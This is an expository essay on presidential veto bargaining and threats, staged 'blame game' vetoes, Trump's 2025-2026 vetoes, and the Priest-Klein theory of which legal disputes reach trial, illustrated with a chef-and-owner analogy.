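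The Family and Medical Leave Act seems to have been a bill of this kind. Cameron and Gibson describe how a Democratic Congress sent it to President George H. W. Bush just before the 1992 election, even though he had publicly opposed it and the Democrats lacked the votes to override a veto. Bush vetoed it, the Democrats campaigned on it, and they enacted it in 1993 after winning the presidency.

According to Cameron and McCarty, this strategy works only when voters are uncertain about the president, and it works best when they think his views are close to their own. The president also has to care more about the policy than Congress does, since otherwise Congress would rather have a law than a campaign issue. Each veto then makes voters think less of him. The journal version, *The politics of blame* (2001), tests the prediction that his approval rating drops after a veto, and Cameron and McCarty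 report that the ratings support it.

On this account, a falling veto rate may only mean that voters have made up their minds about the president, or that the next election is far away. It wouldn't show that Congress had learned which bills he would veto, because Congress knew that all along.

If vetoes come from uncertainty, people should be unsure whether the president will sign a bill when Congress passes it, but if Congress stages vetoes, everybody should expect them. Gilmour's *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes* tested these predictions with news coverage. It examined the bills vetoed in six Congresses between 1987 and 2000, all controlled by the party opposing the president. For each bill, Gilmour read what three national newspapers and *Congressional Quarterly* reported when Congress passed it.

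Gilmour looked at 78 vetoes, leaving out 23 minor or unreported bills. Reporters had called 30 of the vetoes certain or expected, and the president had threatened another 17 without any sign of wavering. Only 13 were uncertain, and 3 came as a surprise. Gilmour put the other 15 in separate categories because the bills had passed with two-thirds majorities or survived the veto through an override.

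Gilmour checked 86 fairly important and controversial bills that became law. Reporters had called a veto certain for none of them, and only one had passed under a veto threat. If reporters often called vetoes wrongly or presidents often bluffed, there would have been many more such cases. This is good evidence that Congress knew what would happen to most of the bills that the president vetoed.

Gilmour's study is weaker evidence that Congress wanted the vetoes than that it foresaw them. He judged that 28 of the 47 foreseeable vetoes were staged, because the bills were popular and refusing them would embarrass the president. He classified the vetoes himself and had advanced the theory in earlier work, but he lists his evidence so that readers can disagree. Many of the foreseeable vetoes in 1995 and 1996 were of spending bills that he thought the new Republican majority didn't want President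 Clinton to veto. *Congressional Quarterly* wrote of one that a veto "could open a fresh round of negotiations". Congress can evidently be sure that the president will refuse a bill without being sure what he would accept instead. That is still bargaining, though not quite as Cameron models it, because in his model every bill might be signed.

Gilmour also looked at cases where one president vetoed two bills on the same subject, since haggling should be easiest to find there. In seven of the twelve such chains from Eisenhower to Clinton, observers had foreseen both vetoes. The clearest case of haggling was a housing bill in 1959, which Congress scaled back after each of two vetoes until Eisenhower signed the third version. His budget director said he "never committed himself in advance". But a chain of vetoes can fit both the haggling and the blame-game accounts, because Congress may pass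 an uncompromising bill to make its point and then a milder one to get a law. Cameron and Gibson cite Clinton's welfare reform as a product of sequential bargaining, whereas Gilmour counts it among the likely blame games.

Cameron found far fewer staged vetoes than Gilmour. He counted only prominent vetoes that came shortly before a presidential election and led to a hopeless override attempt, which by Gilmour's account left five clear cases between 1945 and 1992. In *Vetoes, Bargaining, and Boundary Conditions*, Cameron (2012) argues that staged vetoes need an audience and that most vetoes are too obscure to have one. He thinks staged vetoes are special events but do occur, and that different models fit different vetoes. The disagreement is partly about which vetoes to count. Gilmour's 28 staged vetoes are 36 per cent of the vetoes he analysed, but 28 per cent if the minor bills he excluded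 are counted.

Gilmour's evidence supports Friedrich's rule. It suggests that Congress can usually predict the president's reaction, and Gilmour concludes that the two sides are very good at settling their differences without a veto when neither wants to embarrass the other. If he is right, a low veto rate in ordinary times reflects successful anticipation, while a high rate often reflects attempts to embarrass the other side in public.

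Political theatre seems to have become more common. Cameron and Gibson found that between 1975 and 2018, 24 of the 40 override attempts that failed in the House of Representatives fell short by more than a tenth of the votes required. If the members had been trying to change the law, such hopeless attempts should have been very rare. Much of the theatre never appears in the veto count. In the four years after Republicans won the House in 2010, it voted 54 times to repeal all or part of President Obama's health care law. The Senate, which the Democrats still controlled, ignored these bills, so they never reached Obama.

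## How much do presidential veto threats change legislation?

Presidents and their staff often announce what the president will veto while a bill is still moving through Congress, so legislators don't always have to guess. Because these threats show what the objection was and when it was made, researchers can compare what the bill contained beforehand with what happened to it afterward.

Once both chambers have passed a bill, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on it. He can sign it, return it with his objections, or do nothing, in which case it becomes law without his signature. If Congress's adjournment prevents him from returning the bill, doing nothing kills it, and Congress cannot override this "pocket veto". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* (2020), presidents had cast 2,580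 vetoes by the end of 2019, and Congress had overridden 111.

The framers expected the veto to work mostly unseen. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist* No. 73 that it would often have "a silent and unperceived though forcible operation", because people who feared being blocked would restrain themselves. His argument is close to the rule Friedrich set out about 150 years later.

### Threats that cost nothing

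A president loses little by making an empty threat, so it isn't obvious why Congress should listen to one. Steven Matthews offered an answer in *Veto Threats* (1989), using a model that Cameron and colleagues later tested. In the model, the president can send Congress a message before it makes its single offer. The president faces no penalty for sending the message, even if it is false, and Congress is unsure of the president's preferences.

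Suppose again that last week's menu is at 0 and the chef's ideal point is at 1. The restaurant has a new owner, who may be any of four types.

| Owner's ideal point | Chance | Her message | Chef's offer if owners can't speak first | Chef's offer if they can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | No objection | 1, accepted | 1, accepted |
| 0.6 | 20% | Threat | 1, accepted | 0.5, accepted |
| 0.25 | 30% | Threat | 1, vetoed | 0.5, accepted |
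| −0.2 | 20% | Threat | 1, vetoed | 0.5, vetoed |

If owners can't speak first, the chef takes a risk and offers 1, and half of them veto it. If they can, 70 per cent of them make a threat. Most of those owners would refuse 1, so he does better by offering them 0.5. The veto rate falls from 50 to 20 per cent, and the chef's average distance from his ideal point falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

The owner at 0.6 is bluffing, since she would have accepted 1. Her bluff works because the owner at 0.25 makes the same threat and means it. The owner at 0.9 doesn't threaten because she would get a much plainer menu than she wants. If no owner were like the one at 0.9, every owner would threaten and the chef would learn nothing. Matthews found that threats can work only if the principal might be willing to accept the proposer's favourite.

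The chef never learns the owner's exact ideal point. Suppose a mild threat got the owner an offer of 0.6 and a fierce one got her 0.4. She would choose the mild threat only if her ideal point were above 0.5, but then she would accept anything up to 1, so a chef who heard a mild threat would offer 1 instead of 0.6. Matthews proved that free messages can produce at most two offers, the proposer's favourite and one compromise. The model also always has an equilibrium in which the proposer ignores everything the principal says.

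Now suppose that half of all owners are at 0.25, with 20 per cent at 0.9, 10 per cent at 0.6 and 20 per cent at −0.2. This chef would offer 0.5 even if nobody could speak, and talking only lets the owner at 0.9 reassure him and get 1. In both restaurants, owners who threaten are offered menus half a unit plainer than owners who don't. But the threats caused that difference only in the first restaurant, because in the second the owners who threatened would have been offered 0.5 anyway. To measure what a threat achieves, a researcher needs to know what the proposer would have offered without it, and nobody observes that directly.

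### What Congress changed

Cameron and colleagues' substitute was the bill as it stood when the president threatened it. They started with the 2,284 bills of at least modest importance that Congress sent to presidents from Truman to George H. W. Bush, leaving out bills that it passed again after a veto. They studied all 162 of these that were vetoed and a random sample of 281 that were signed. Coders read official papers, legislative histories and newspapers to find out whether the president had threatened each bill, what he had objected to, and whether Congress later changed it.

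Presidents threatened to veto 106 of the 443 bills. Congress conceded nothing on 33 of these, something on 63, and everything on 10. These figures understate how often threats brought concessions, because the sample includes every veto but only a small share of the signed bills. With the study's weights applied, Congress conceded at least something on about 90 per cent of threatened bills and everything on about a quarter.

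The president vetoed all 33 bills on which Congress had conceded nothing. Congress often had good reason to hold firm, since it overrode six of those vetoes and came within ten votes of overriding another twelve. In five more cases, Congress seemed to be trying to embarrass the president before an election, and its refusal to concede on the other ten bills has no obvious explanation.

Cameron and colleagues also tested a rival model by Daniel Ingberman and Dennis Yao (1991), in which a president is penalized for breaking a public pledge. Ronald Reagan seems to have wanted to bind himself this way when he dared Congress to "make my day" by sending him a tax increase. But presidents signed about 53 per cent of threatened bills, after weighting, with only some of their objections met. That outcome would be rare if presidents usually bound themselves, so most threats seem meant to start bargaining,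 as Matthews assumed.

The 90 per cent figure doesn't show that threats caused all those changes. Bills often change a good deal before they pass, and Congress might have dropped some of the offending provisions anyway. It might also have included some to give up later. The coders recorded whether Congress made concessions but not how far policy moved, so a trivial amendment and a large one both count as "some". The study leaves out bills that never passed, which may include the threats' greatest successes. Congress also couldn't rely on a warning, because 93 of the 162 vetoes came without one, mostly on ordinary bills.

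A veto can also work as a threat about the next version of a bill. Cameron (2000), in *Veto Bargaining*, studied all 434 vetoes from 1945 to 1992. According to Cameron's later survey, presidents vetoed only about 2 per cent of the bills Congress passed, but as many as 20 per cent of the very important ones when the other party controlled Congress. The average is low because so many bills are minor. A simple count gives the same weight to two of Harry Truman's 1947 vetoes, one of a bill for the relief of one child's legal guardian and the other of the Taft-Hartley Act, a major labour law that Congress enacted over his veto.

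Cameron compared the votes on successive versions of the same bill to see whether Congress made concessions after a veto. A legislator halfway between the status quo and a bill is indifferent between them, so this midpoint should separate the yes votes from the no votes. If the status quo is at 0 and Congress moves the bill from 1 to 0.8, the dividing line moves from 0.5 to 0.4. Because the status quo stays the same, a shift in the line towards the president implies that the bill has moved towards him too.

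According to Cameron's survey, such shifts in legislation are common and apparently substantial. A summary of the book, adambrown.info's *Cameron*, reports that 80 per cent of bills passed again after a veto contained concessions. Those concessions are measured against the first version the president vetoed, which Congress may have made extreme because it expected to haggle. The figure also covers only bills that Congress cared enough about to try again, since a veto usually ends less important legislation.

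### The case that threats fail

Many political scientists have doubted that veto threats achieve much. Hassell and Kernell (2016), writing for LSE, describe the argument as a dilemma. If Congress doesn't believe a threat, it has little reason to change the bill. If the threat is so credible that Congress can work out the least the president would accept, it will offer him only that, leaving him no better off than under existing law.

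Their reply rests on the threats made in Statements of Administration Policy, the formal written positions on pending bills that the White House has issued regularly since the 1980s. In *Veto Rhetoric*, Kernell argues that these threats are counter-offers, because they always propose provisions or wording that would let the president sign. They are also public, so the president's allies in Congress know which parts of a bill to fight.

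Hassell and Kernell tested this on riders, unrelated provisions that legislators attach to bills Congress has to pass, in this case the annual spending bills. Riders should be hard for a president to stop, because vetoing a spending bill may leave part of the government without money, and in Romer and Rosenthal's model a bad status quo strengthens the proposer, here Congress.

Among 989 riders from 1985 to 2008, a veto threat raised the chance of removal before final passage from 18 to 58 per cent, with other measured differences held constant. Threats had little or no effect in the House of Representatives, where the majority has firm control. In the Senate, where a minority can hold up a bill by filibustering (refusing to let debate end), threats made a filibuster 14 per cent more likely and removal 15 per cent more likely. They also made it 19 per cent more likely that the Senate would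 deadlock and leave the matter to later negotiations with the House over a combined spending bill.

This comparison uses the unthreatened riders to estimate what would have happened without a threat, so the result depends on how alike the two groups were. Presidents presumably threaten the riders they dislike most. Those may be the ones the majority most wants to keep, in which case the comparison understates the effect. But a president may also prefer to threaten riders that are already likely to fail, so that he can claim a victory, and then the comparison overstates it. More than four fifths of the threatened riders came from the House Appropriations Committee. If many were too extreme for the Senate, it would have removed them anyway, and the threats would still seem to have had an effect in the Senate but not in the House. The extra filibusters count somewhat against this explanation,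 because they suggest that the Senate majority hadn't decided to drop the riders itself.

Guenther and Kernell (2021), in *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, extended the work to every threatened bill that passed between 1985 and 2016. Congress dropped about half of the provisions that presidents had objected to, a far greater share than it dropped of comparable provisions that drew no threat. The House was more likely to pass provisions the president objected to, and the Senate was more likely to accommodate him. Guenther and Kernell attribute the older pessimism about veto threats to two assumptions in the models: that threats carry little information, and that Congress acts as one body in full control of its agenda.

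Their evidence is good enough to reject the view that threats usually achieve nothing, but it doesn't refute the other half of the dilemma, about how much the president gains. When Congress drops a rider, existing law on that subject stays in force, so the president gets no more than the minimum that a veto guarantees in the basic model.

### Threatened bills that never passed

Cameron and colleagues studied only bills that Congress passed, as did Guenther and Kernell, but most threatened bills never pass. The Congressional Research Service followed 347 written threats by George W. Bush and Barack Obama against non-spending bills. It separated threats made in the president's own name from milder ones, in which his senior advisers said they would recommend a veto.

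| Who made the threat | Threats | Bill never reached the president | Signed | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 67 | 50 | 5 | 12 |
| Senior advisers | 280 | 244 | 33 | 3 |

About 85 per cent of the threats concerned bills that never reached the president. The threats can't be credited with killing all of these bills, because most bills in Congress die anyway and the figures include no comparable bills without threats. Some may also have survived as parts of other bills, which the count doesn't track. A bill is counted twice if the president threatened it twice.

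The two rows also show how selection can mislead. Congress passed 25 per cent of the bills that the president personally threatened but only 13 per cent of those that his advisers threatened. It is more plausible that presidents save their strongest language for bills that Congress is determined to send them than that a personal threat helps a bill pass. The president vetoed 12 of the 17 bills that reached him after a personal threat, compared with 3 of the 36 that reached him after a threat from his advisers. A threat from advisers leaves him room to sign if he gets a reasonable offer.

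The president's allies sometimes block a bill before he has to veto it. Cameron notes that in 2007 and 2008 Republican senators filibustered many bills that Bush would presumably have vetoed. They may have wanted to spare an unpopular president more bad publicity, or to take credit for defeating the bills. Either way, a filibuster like this lowers the veto count without bringing Congress closer to the president's views.

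### Two vetoes in Trump's second term

Presidents had cast 2,597 vetoes before Donald Trump's second term began in January 2025, according to the U.S. Senate's *Vetoes by President Donald J. Trump*. In April 2026, Ballotpedia's *Donald Trump* listed two vetoes from the second term, both dated 29 December 2025. Republicans held both chambers of Congress in the first two years of that term.

Trump vetoed two bills that had met no recorded opposition in either chamber. One would have reduced what Colorado communities had to pay for a drinking-water pipeline, and the other would have added part of Everglades National Park to land reserved for the Miccosukee Tribe in Florida. Trump objected to the cost of both, but in his message on the Florida bill he also complained that the tribe had obstructed his immigration policies. Price and Kinnard (2025), in *Trump issues the first vetoes of his term*,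 reported that the vetoes had the effect of punishing backers who had opposed him on other issues.

The House tried to override both vetoes on 8 January 2026 and failed. Fox News' *Trump calls for massive defense budget, addresses Greenland acquisition and Venezuela* (2026) reported that more than 20 Republicans defied Trump on each bill. Most other Republicans voted to sustain vetoes of bills they had let through without a recorded objection. Cameron's survey cites research by Keith Krehbiel, who found that legislators who were nearly indifferent about a bill are the most likely to switch sides before an override vote. The switching here extended far beyond that group. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Vetoes Survive Challenge Despite Republican Concerns* (2026), some members of both parties saw the vetoes as retribution. If they were right, Congress could learn from the vetoes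 that a member who crossed the president on one subject might lose a bill on another, such as a water pipeline.

Two vetoes in a Congress would be few even for a president whose party controls both chambers. Cameron's survey found that since 1950 presidents had averaged about 3.5 vetoes per two-year Congress under unified government and somewhat over 12 under divided government, excluding pocket vetoes and bills for named individuals. The obvious explanation is that Republican majorities mostly pass bills that a Republican president likes, but a president can still need veto threats under unified government. Bush made them against 40 riders in 2003 and 2004, when Republicans held both chambers and he cast unusually few vetoes. Republican leaders under Trump may likewise have dropped or changed bills that they expected him to veto.

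A veto can also protect what a president has already done on his own authority. Cameron's example is a 2008 bill to ban waterboarding, an interrogation method the CIA had used at the president's direction. Bush vetoed the bill, and the practice remained available. In the model, the president first moves the status quo to his own ideal point. His acceptance set then contains only that point, so Congress can undo his action only by overriding his veto.

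Trump imposed tariffs on Canada by declaring an emergency. In February 2026 the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency, with six Republicans in favour. The Senate had passed a similar resolution by 51 to 48 in April 2025. *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) predicted that Trump would veto the new resolution if the Senate agreed to it. An expected veto can discourage members from passing such a measure, but it can also make a yes vote easier for members who want to register a protest without changing the policy.

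The attempts to limit Trump's war in Iran are harder to interpret. In April 2026 a House resolution against further strikes failed 213 to 214. The Express Tribune's *US lawmakers reject bid to block Trump's Iran strikes* (2026) called the effort largely symbolic because of the expected veto. In late June the Senate rejected a war powers resolution a day after a similar measure had passed. Trump had harangued Republican senators in person between the two votes, according to Mascaro's *Senate Republicans reject war powers resolution after Trump berates them* (2026). In July the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up another resolution, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP blocks push to limit Trump’s war powers* (2026).

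The president could have vetoed any of these resolutions that needed his signature, yet he worked hard to stop members from voting for them. He had done the same over Canada, when he used social media to threaten Republicans who opposed his tariffs moments before the vote closed (Desrochers and Hill 2026). This suggests that Republicans who held back feared his anger at least as much as his veto. Bachrach and Baratz would still call that power, because the members complied under threat of a sanction. But it isn't veto power, so attributing every missing bill to the veto would overestimate its effect.

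The absence of a veto doesn't show that the president approved of a bill. In July 2026, Trump said he would not sign a bipartisan housing bill, but he did not threaten to veto it. The bill could become law without his signature, as ABC News' *Trump says he 'will not sign' bipartisan housing bill* (2026) explained.

Timing may also have kept the count down. Cameron describes a model by Nolan McCarty (1997) in which presidents have more reason to veto bills early in a term, because a reputation for toughness will bring them concessions for years. In the model, Congress knows this and avoids provoking them, so early vetoes are rare. McCarty found support for this pattern in the dates of past vetoes. The same incentives could help explain why Trump vetoed nothing for the first eleven months, although agreement within his party explains that equally well.

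Just before the midterm elections of November 2026, Trump warned that he might have to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won a majority. He predicted that after a month or two of vetoes "they come over and make a deal" (Political Wire, *Trump Warns He’ll Become ‘Mr. Veto’*, 2026), which is close to Cameron's account of haggling. On 27 November, *Trump dubs himself ‘Veto Corleone’ as Democrats prepare to take power* (Reed, 2026) reported that he had repeated the warning but also signalled that he was willing to work with Democrats.

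Past experience suggests that vetoes will become more common if the president faces a Democratic House. In Cameron's data, presidents issued about 7.5 vetoes per Congress when the opposition held just over half the House seats, and about one more for each additional percentage point of seats. The ideological distance between the president and the typical member, which the bargaining models emphasise, predicted the number of vetoes very poorly. A jump in vetoes in 2027 would therefore be normal for a president facing an opposition majority, and he would probably have less influence over legislation than before.

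## What do contested cases reveal about uncontested ones?

Vetoed bills are an unrepresentative sample of the bills Congress might have passed, because many bills a president would veto die or change before they reach him. Legal scholars have the same problem with trials. Most legal disputes never reach a verdict, so anyone who studies verdicts sees only the disputes that the two sides couldn't resolve themselves. Both are examples of a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases observed are not a random sample of all cases.

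Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, offered a theory of which disputes reach trial. The theory implies that the share of trials that plaintiffs win may reveal almost nothing about whether the law favours them.

### Oysters in court

Suppose a diner falls ill after eating the chef's oysters and sues the restaurant for $100,000. The restaurant is legally liable if the oysters spent more than two hours out of the fridge. The true time decides the case, but neither side knows it exactly. Each side makes its own estimate, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half an hour.

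Say the diner's lawyer estimates two hours, exactly the legal limit. She gives her client a 50 per cent chance of winning. The restaurant's lawyer estimates an hour and a half, one standard deviation below the limit, and gives the diner a 16 per cent chance. A trial would cost each side $10,000, and settling would cost nothing. The diner expects to win $50,000 on average and pay $10,000 in costs, so she won't settle for less than $40,000. The restaurant expects to lose $16,000 plus its costs, so it won't pay more than $26,000. No settlement suits both, so they go to trial.

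Now suppose the oysters were out for much longer, and the lawyers estimate three and a half hours and three hours. The estimates are still half an hour apart, but both lawyers now think the diner will almost certainly win. Her lawyer puts the chance at 99.9 per cent and the restaurant's lawyer puts it at 97.7 per cent. She will accept anything above $89,900 and the restaurant will pay up to $107,700, so they settle.

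In general, Priest and Klein assumed that a case goes to trial if

P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J

where P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the sum at stake. In the oyster case the right-hand side is 20 percentage points. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, a 2025 review of the theory and its tests, point out that the same disagreement about the facts produces a gap of 34 points near the legal standard but only about 2 points far from it. Trials therefore cluster around the standard.

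The more accurate the lawyers are, the more tightly the tried cases cluster around the two-hour limit. If they were so accurate that only cases within a minute of the limit went to trial, about as many would fall above it as below it, and diners would win about half.

Suppose the legislature then cuts the limit to one hour. A restaurant that left its oysters out for ninety minutes used to have a good defence. Now it has none, and its lawyer knows this, so it settles. Most cases that go to trial now involve oysters left out for about an hour, and diners again win about half. The law is much stricter, but the win rate hasn't changed. Priest and Klein concluded that the rate would tend to stay constant "regardless of changes in the underlying standards applied".

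They expected a win rate of one half only if both sides had the same amount at stake. A restaurant that would lose its reputation as well as $100,000 will pay more to avoid a trial. It will settle more of the cases it might lose, and diners will win fewer than half of the cases that go to trial.

### How far the result holds

Priest and Klein supported their claims with simulations and graphs. More than thirty years later, Lee and Klerman (2016) proved in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* that if the stakes are equal, the plaintiffs' win rate converges on one half as the two sides' errors shrink towards zero. The distribution of disputes hardly matters, so long as it is continuous, bounded and nowhere zero.

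But if the errors shrank to zero, every case would settle and there would be no trials to count. Priest and Klein thought American courts were close to this limit, because only about 1 per cent of cases reached trial and they assumed the rest settled. In fact, judges decide many cases on motions before trial. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at about two thirds, and report that in other countries it is often 20 per cent or lower.

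With errors of a realistic size, selection hides only part of a change in the law. Suppose there are 600 oyster disputes. The oysters were out for 60 to 90 minutes in 300 of them, 90 to 120 minutes in 200, and 120 to 150 minutes in 100. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every case within half an hour of the legal limit goes to trial and the rest settle.

| | Limit of 120 minutes | Limit of 90 minutes |
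|---|---|---|
| Share of all 600 diners with a good claim | 17% | 50% |
| Diners' win rate at trial | 33% | 40% |

The change in the law triples the number of good claims, but the win rate at trial rises only from 33 to 40 per cent. In the second column, half of all the diners have good claims, yet those who go to trial win only 40 per cent of the time, so selection needn't move the win rate towards one half. Lee and Klerman found that it does so reliably only when the two sides are very accurate.

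Klerman and Lee (2014) argued in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* that researchers can still learn something about the law from win rates, because selection is partial. In their version of the Priest-Klein model, a legal change that favours plaintiffs always raises their win rate if the distribution of disputes is log-concave. For groups like those in the table, this means the square of each group's size is at least the product of its neighbours' sizes. The disputes above meet the condition, since 200 × 200 is more than 300 × 100.

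If the middle group had only 100 disputes, they wouldn't meet it. Diners would win 100 of 200 trials under the 120-minute limit and 100 of 400 under the 90-minute limit, so their win rate would fall from 50 to 25 per cent even though the law had moved in their favour.

Jonah Gelbach objects that nobody can tell which situation they are in. He took issue with Klerman and Lee in a 2016 revision of *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, whose first version (Gelbach, 2013) predates their article. The normal distribution is log-concave, but a Student's t distribution with 50 degrees of freedom, which looks almost identical on a graph, is not. The "quality" of a dispute is also an abstraction that no one measures, so it is hard to see what evidence could establish the shape of its distribution. Gelbach thought that assuming log-concavity was little different from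 assuming that selection doesn't matter.

He also showed that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee a win rate of one half. In Priest and Klein's model, accuracy improves because errors become smaller, but it can also improve because errors of the same size become rarer. Suppose the two sides agree about nearly every case, but in one case in a thousand each is certain that it will win, and the plaintiff turns out to be right in all of these. Only these cases go to trial, so plaintiffs win every trial, even if the disagreements become ten times rarer.

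Other models assume that only one side knows how strong the case is. If the restaurant knows how long the oysters were out and the diner makes a single settlement demand, the restaurants with the worst records will pay it. Those with good defences will refuse, and diners will lose most of the trials. The chef who gambled on a new owner was in a similar position, because moderate owners accepted his offer and only extreme ones vetoed it. In such models the contested cases come from one end of the range, not the middle. Steven Shavell proved in 1996 that these models can produce any win rate.

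### What court records show

The best direct evidence of selection comes from medical malpractice. Klerman and Lee describe a study by David Studdert and Michelle Mello (2007), who had experts review the files of both settled and tried claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10 per cent went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of those that involved no error. Anyone who looked only at trials would therefore think patients' claims were weaker than they are. This could be because doctors know more than their patients about what went wrong, or because they have a reputation to lose as well as money.

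Selection isn't always this visible. Eric Helland, Klerman and Lee, in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018), used closing statements from New York cases, which record settlements as well as judgments. The average settlement was very close to the average judgment, and the two distributions looked similar. The simplest reading is that there was little or no selection, but they showed that versions of the standard models could also fit the data.

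Most studies that test whether plaintiffs win half of all trials find that they don't. A fairer test is whether the win rate gets closer to one half as fewer cases go to trial. Waldfogel (1995) compared American judges and types of case in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* and found that it does. According to Klerman and Lee, the win rates he found were very close to 50 per cent where about a tenth of cases went to trial, and varied widely where trials were common.

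Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, repeated this test in Taiwan, where the courts are very different. Only 24 per cent of their 476,709 cases settled, and plaintiffs won at least part of their claim in roughly 85 per cent of the rest. They grouped the cases by court, procedure, subject and year. In groups where the settlement rate was 10 percentage points higher, the win rate was about 2.2 points closer to 50 per cent. The effect was about half as large when they left out debt collection, where companies pursuing unpaid bills nearly always win. They found no effect in cases worth more than $75,000.

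These results support the idea that easy cases drop out first, but they don't show that win rates are uninformative. Klerman and Lee know of only one direct test of that stronger claim. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue (1995) expected people who lost their jobs in a recession to bring weaker discrimination suits, because other work was harder to find. If selection were complete, plaintiffs would have won as often as in good times, but their win rate fell.

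### Only the proposer decides

A proposer can drop a proposal alone, but settling a lawsuit takes both sides, so the closest legal equivalent is the decision whether to sue. In the simplest version, which Chang and Hubbard set out, a plaintiff sues only if the chance of winning multiplied by the sum at stake is greater than the cost of the lawsuit. If a lawsuit costs $900, a claim for $1,000 is worth bringing only if the chance of winning is above 90 per cent, while for a claim for $90,000 any chance above 1 per cent is enough. Courts should therefore see mostly strong small claims and a mixture of strong and weak large ones.

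In Taiwan's courts of first instance, plaintiffs did win less often as the stakes rose. The pattern didn't hold for appeals, although appellants face a similar decision. In *The Government as Litigant*, Eisenberg and Farber (1999) used about 350,000 American federal cases to test a fuller model of the decision to sue, in which plaintiffs win more often when suing costs them more and less often when more is at stake. They correctly predicted how cases involving the government would differ from private ones, except in discrimination suits by workers. They expected workers who sued the government to win more often than those who sued private employers, but they won less often.

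The same reasoning gives a rule for proposals. Suppose a proposer gains g if the principal approves a proposal and loses k if she vetoes it, and gets nothing by staying silent. If p is the chance of approval, submitting is worth pg − (1 − p)k on average. This is at least zero when

p ≥ k/(g + k)

The plaintiff's rule is a special case. A plaintiff who spends $900 pursuing a $1,000 claim gains $100 if the claim succeeds and loses $900 if it fails, so the threshold probability of winning is 900/(100 + 900), or 90 per cent.

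The rule also works when the alternative is a safer proposal instead of silence. For the chef choosing between oysters and chicken, g is the 4 he would gain by getting oysters instead of chicken, and k is the 6 he would lose if the oysters were vetoed, so the threshold is again 60 per cent.

Now let g be 1 and k be 9, because a veto embarrasses the chef in front of his staff and leaves him a day behind with his orders. However strict the owner is, the chef submits a menu only if he thinks the owner is at most 10 per cent likely to veto it.

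Suppose two chefs each have 100 ideas a year. One works for a lenient owner, who is 98 per cent likely to approve each of 90 ideas and 60 per cent likely to approve each of the other 10. The other works for a strict owner, who is 98 per cent likely to approve each of 10 ideas and 60 per cent likely to approve each of the other 90. Both chefs judge the odds correctly.

| | Menus submitted if a veto costs 9 | Veto rate | Menus submitted if a veto costs 1 | Veto rate |
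|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient owner | 90 | 2% | 100 | 6% |
| Strict owner | 10 | 2% | 100 | 36% |

When a veto hurts the chefs badly, both owners have a veto rate of 2 per cent, although the lenient owner's chef has shelved 10 ideas and the strict owner's chef 90. The strict owner casts fewer vetoes, about one every five years, compared with nearly two a year for the lenient owner. If the chefs lose only 1 from a veto, the threshold drops to 50 per cent, so they submit everything and the owners' veto rates are far apart. A veto rate can thus be a reasonable guide to how strict a principal is if rejection does the proposer little harm. The more rejection hurts, the more the rate reflects the proposer's stakes.

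The veto rate also reflects the proposer's skill. If the strict owner's chef could foresee her decision on every idea, he would submit only the 64 or so that she would approve. He would submit six times as many menus as the cautious chef who can't tell which risky ideas will pass, and his veto rate would be lower. An overconfident chef would get more vetoes than he expects. If k is 9 and the owner vetoes 30 per cent of a long run of menus, the chef has misjudged either her tastes or his own chances.

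In the staged vetoes that Gilmour described, Congress gains from embarrassing the president, so k is negative and the rule sets no minimum chance of approval.

Veto records and court records also leave out different cases. Litigants settle cases with an obvious winner, so the cases that reach trial are the close ones. The chef holds back menus that would obviously fail but submits those that will obviously pass, and the owner approves them. The veto rate therefore does not tend towards one half. It can stay near zero indefinitely, and the chef can lower it further by splitting each safe menu into several smaller proposals.

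### Finding the boundary

Even a few vetoes can show where a principal's limit lies, provided they fall close to it. Suppose last week's menu, the status quo, is at 0 on a scale from plain to adventurous food, and the owner approves a menu at 0.75 but vetoes one at 0.85. The most adventurous menu she will accept lies between those two. In the basic bargaining model, with the status quo at 0, this limit is twice her ideal point, so her ideal point must be between 0.375 and 0.425. Fifty approvals of menus at 0.3 would show only that her ideal point is at least 0.15.

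Waldfogel drew a similar inference from trials. He used judges' trial rates and win rates together to estimate the decision standard for three types of case, how uncertain the two sides were, and how unequal their stakes were. Neither rate would have been enough alone, because a win rate of one half is compatible with any standard. His estimates depend on the Priest-Klein model being roughly right.

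Inferring a principal's limit from her vetoes also requires assumptions. We have to assume that she read both menus, that her tastes and the status quo stayed the same, and that she judged each menu on its merits. An owner who vetoes 0.85 to get a better offer next week may have a limit well above 0.85. Some members of Congress suspected that President Trump vetoed the Colorado pipeline bill as retribution. If he did, the veto would be a poor guide to how much he would spend on water.

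A vetoed proposal is usually one that the proposer expected to pass. Suppose the owner detests oysters, as everyone in the kitchen knows, but often changes her mind about puddings. The chef never submits oysters and often guesses wrong about puddings, so the owner vetoes only puddings. A researcher who inferred her tastes from these vetoes would conclude that she cared mostly about dessert. Vetoes are concentrated where the principal is hard to predict, which may not be where she is strictest.

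Rejection data, the record of vetoed proposals, also accumulates more slowly when the proposer forecasts better. A principal can partly make up for this by giving reasons. If the owner writes "too much cream" beside the pudding she refuses, the chef also learns something about the soups. Similarly, a legislature can learn how to draft its next statute from a court's opinion striking down an earlier one.

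## Do agencies and legislatures obey courts in advance?

When a court strikes down a new regulation, the old one usually stays in force. But a court can act only if somebody sues, and the legislature can respond to its ruling with a new statute. An agency that wants its rule to survive therefore has to predict what both judges and legislators will do, and judges have to predict how legislators will respond.

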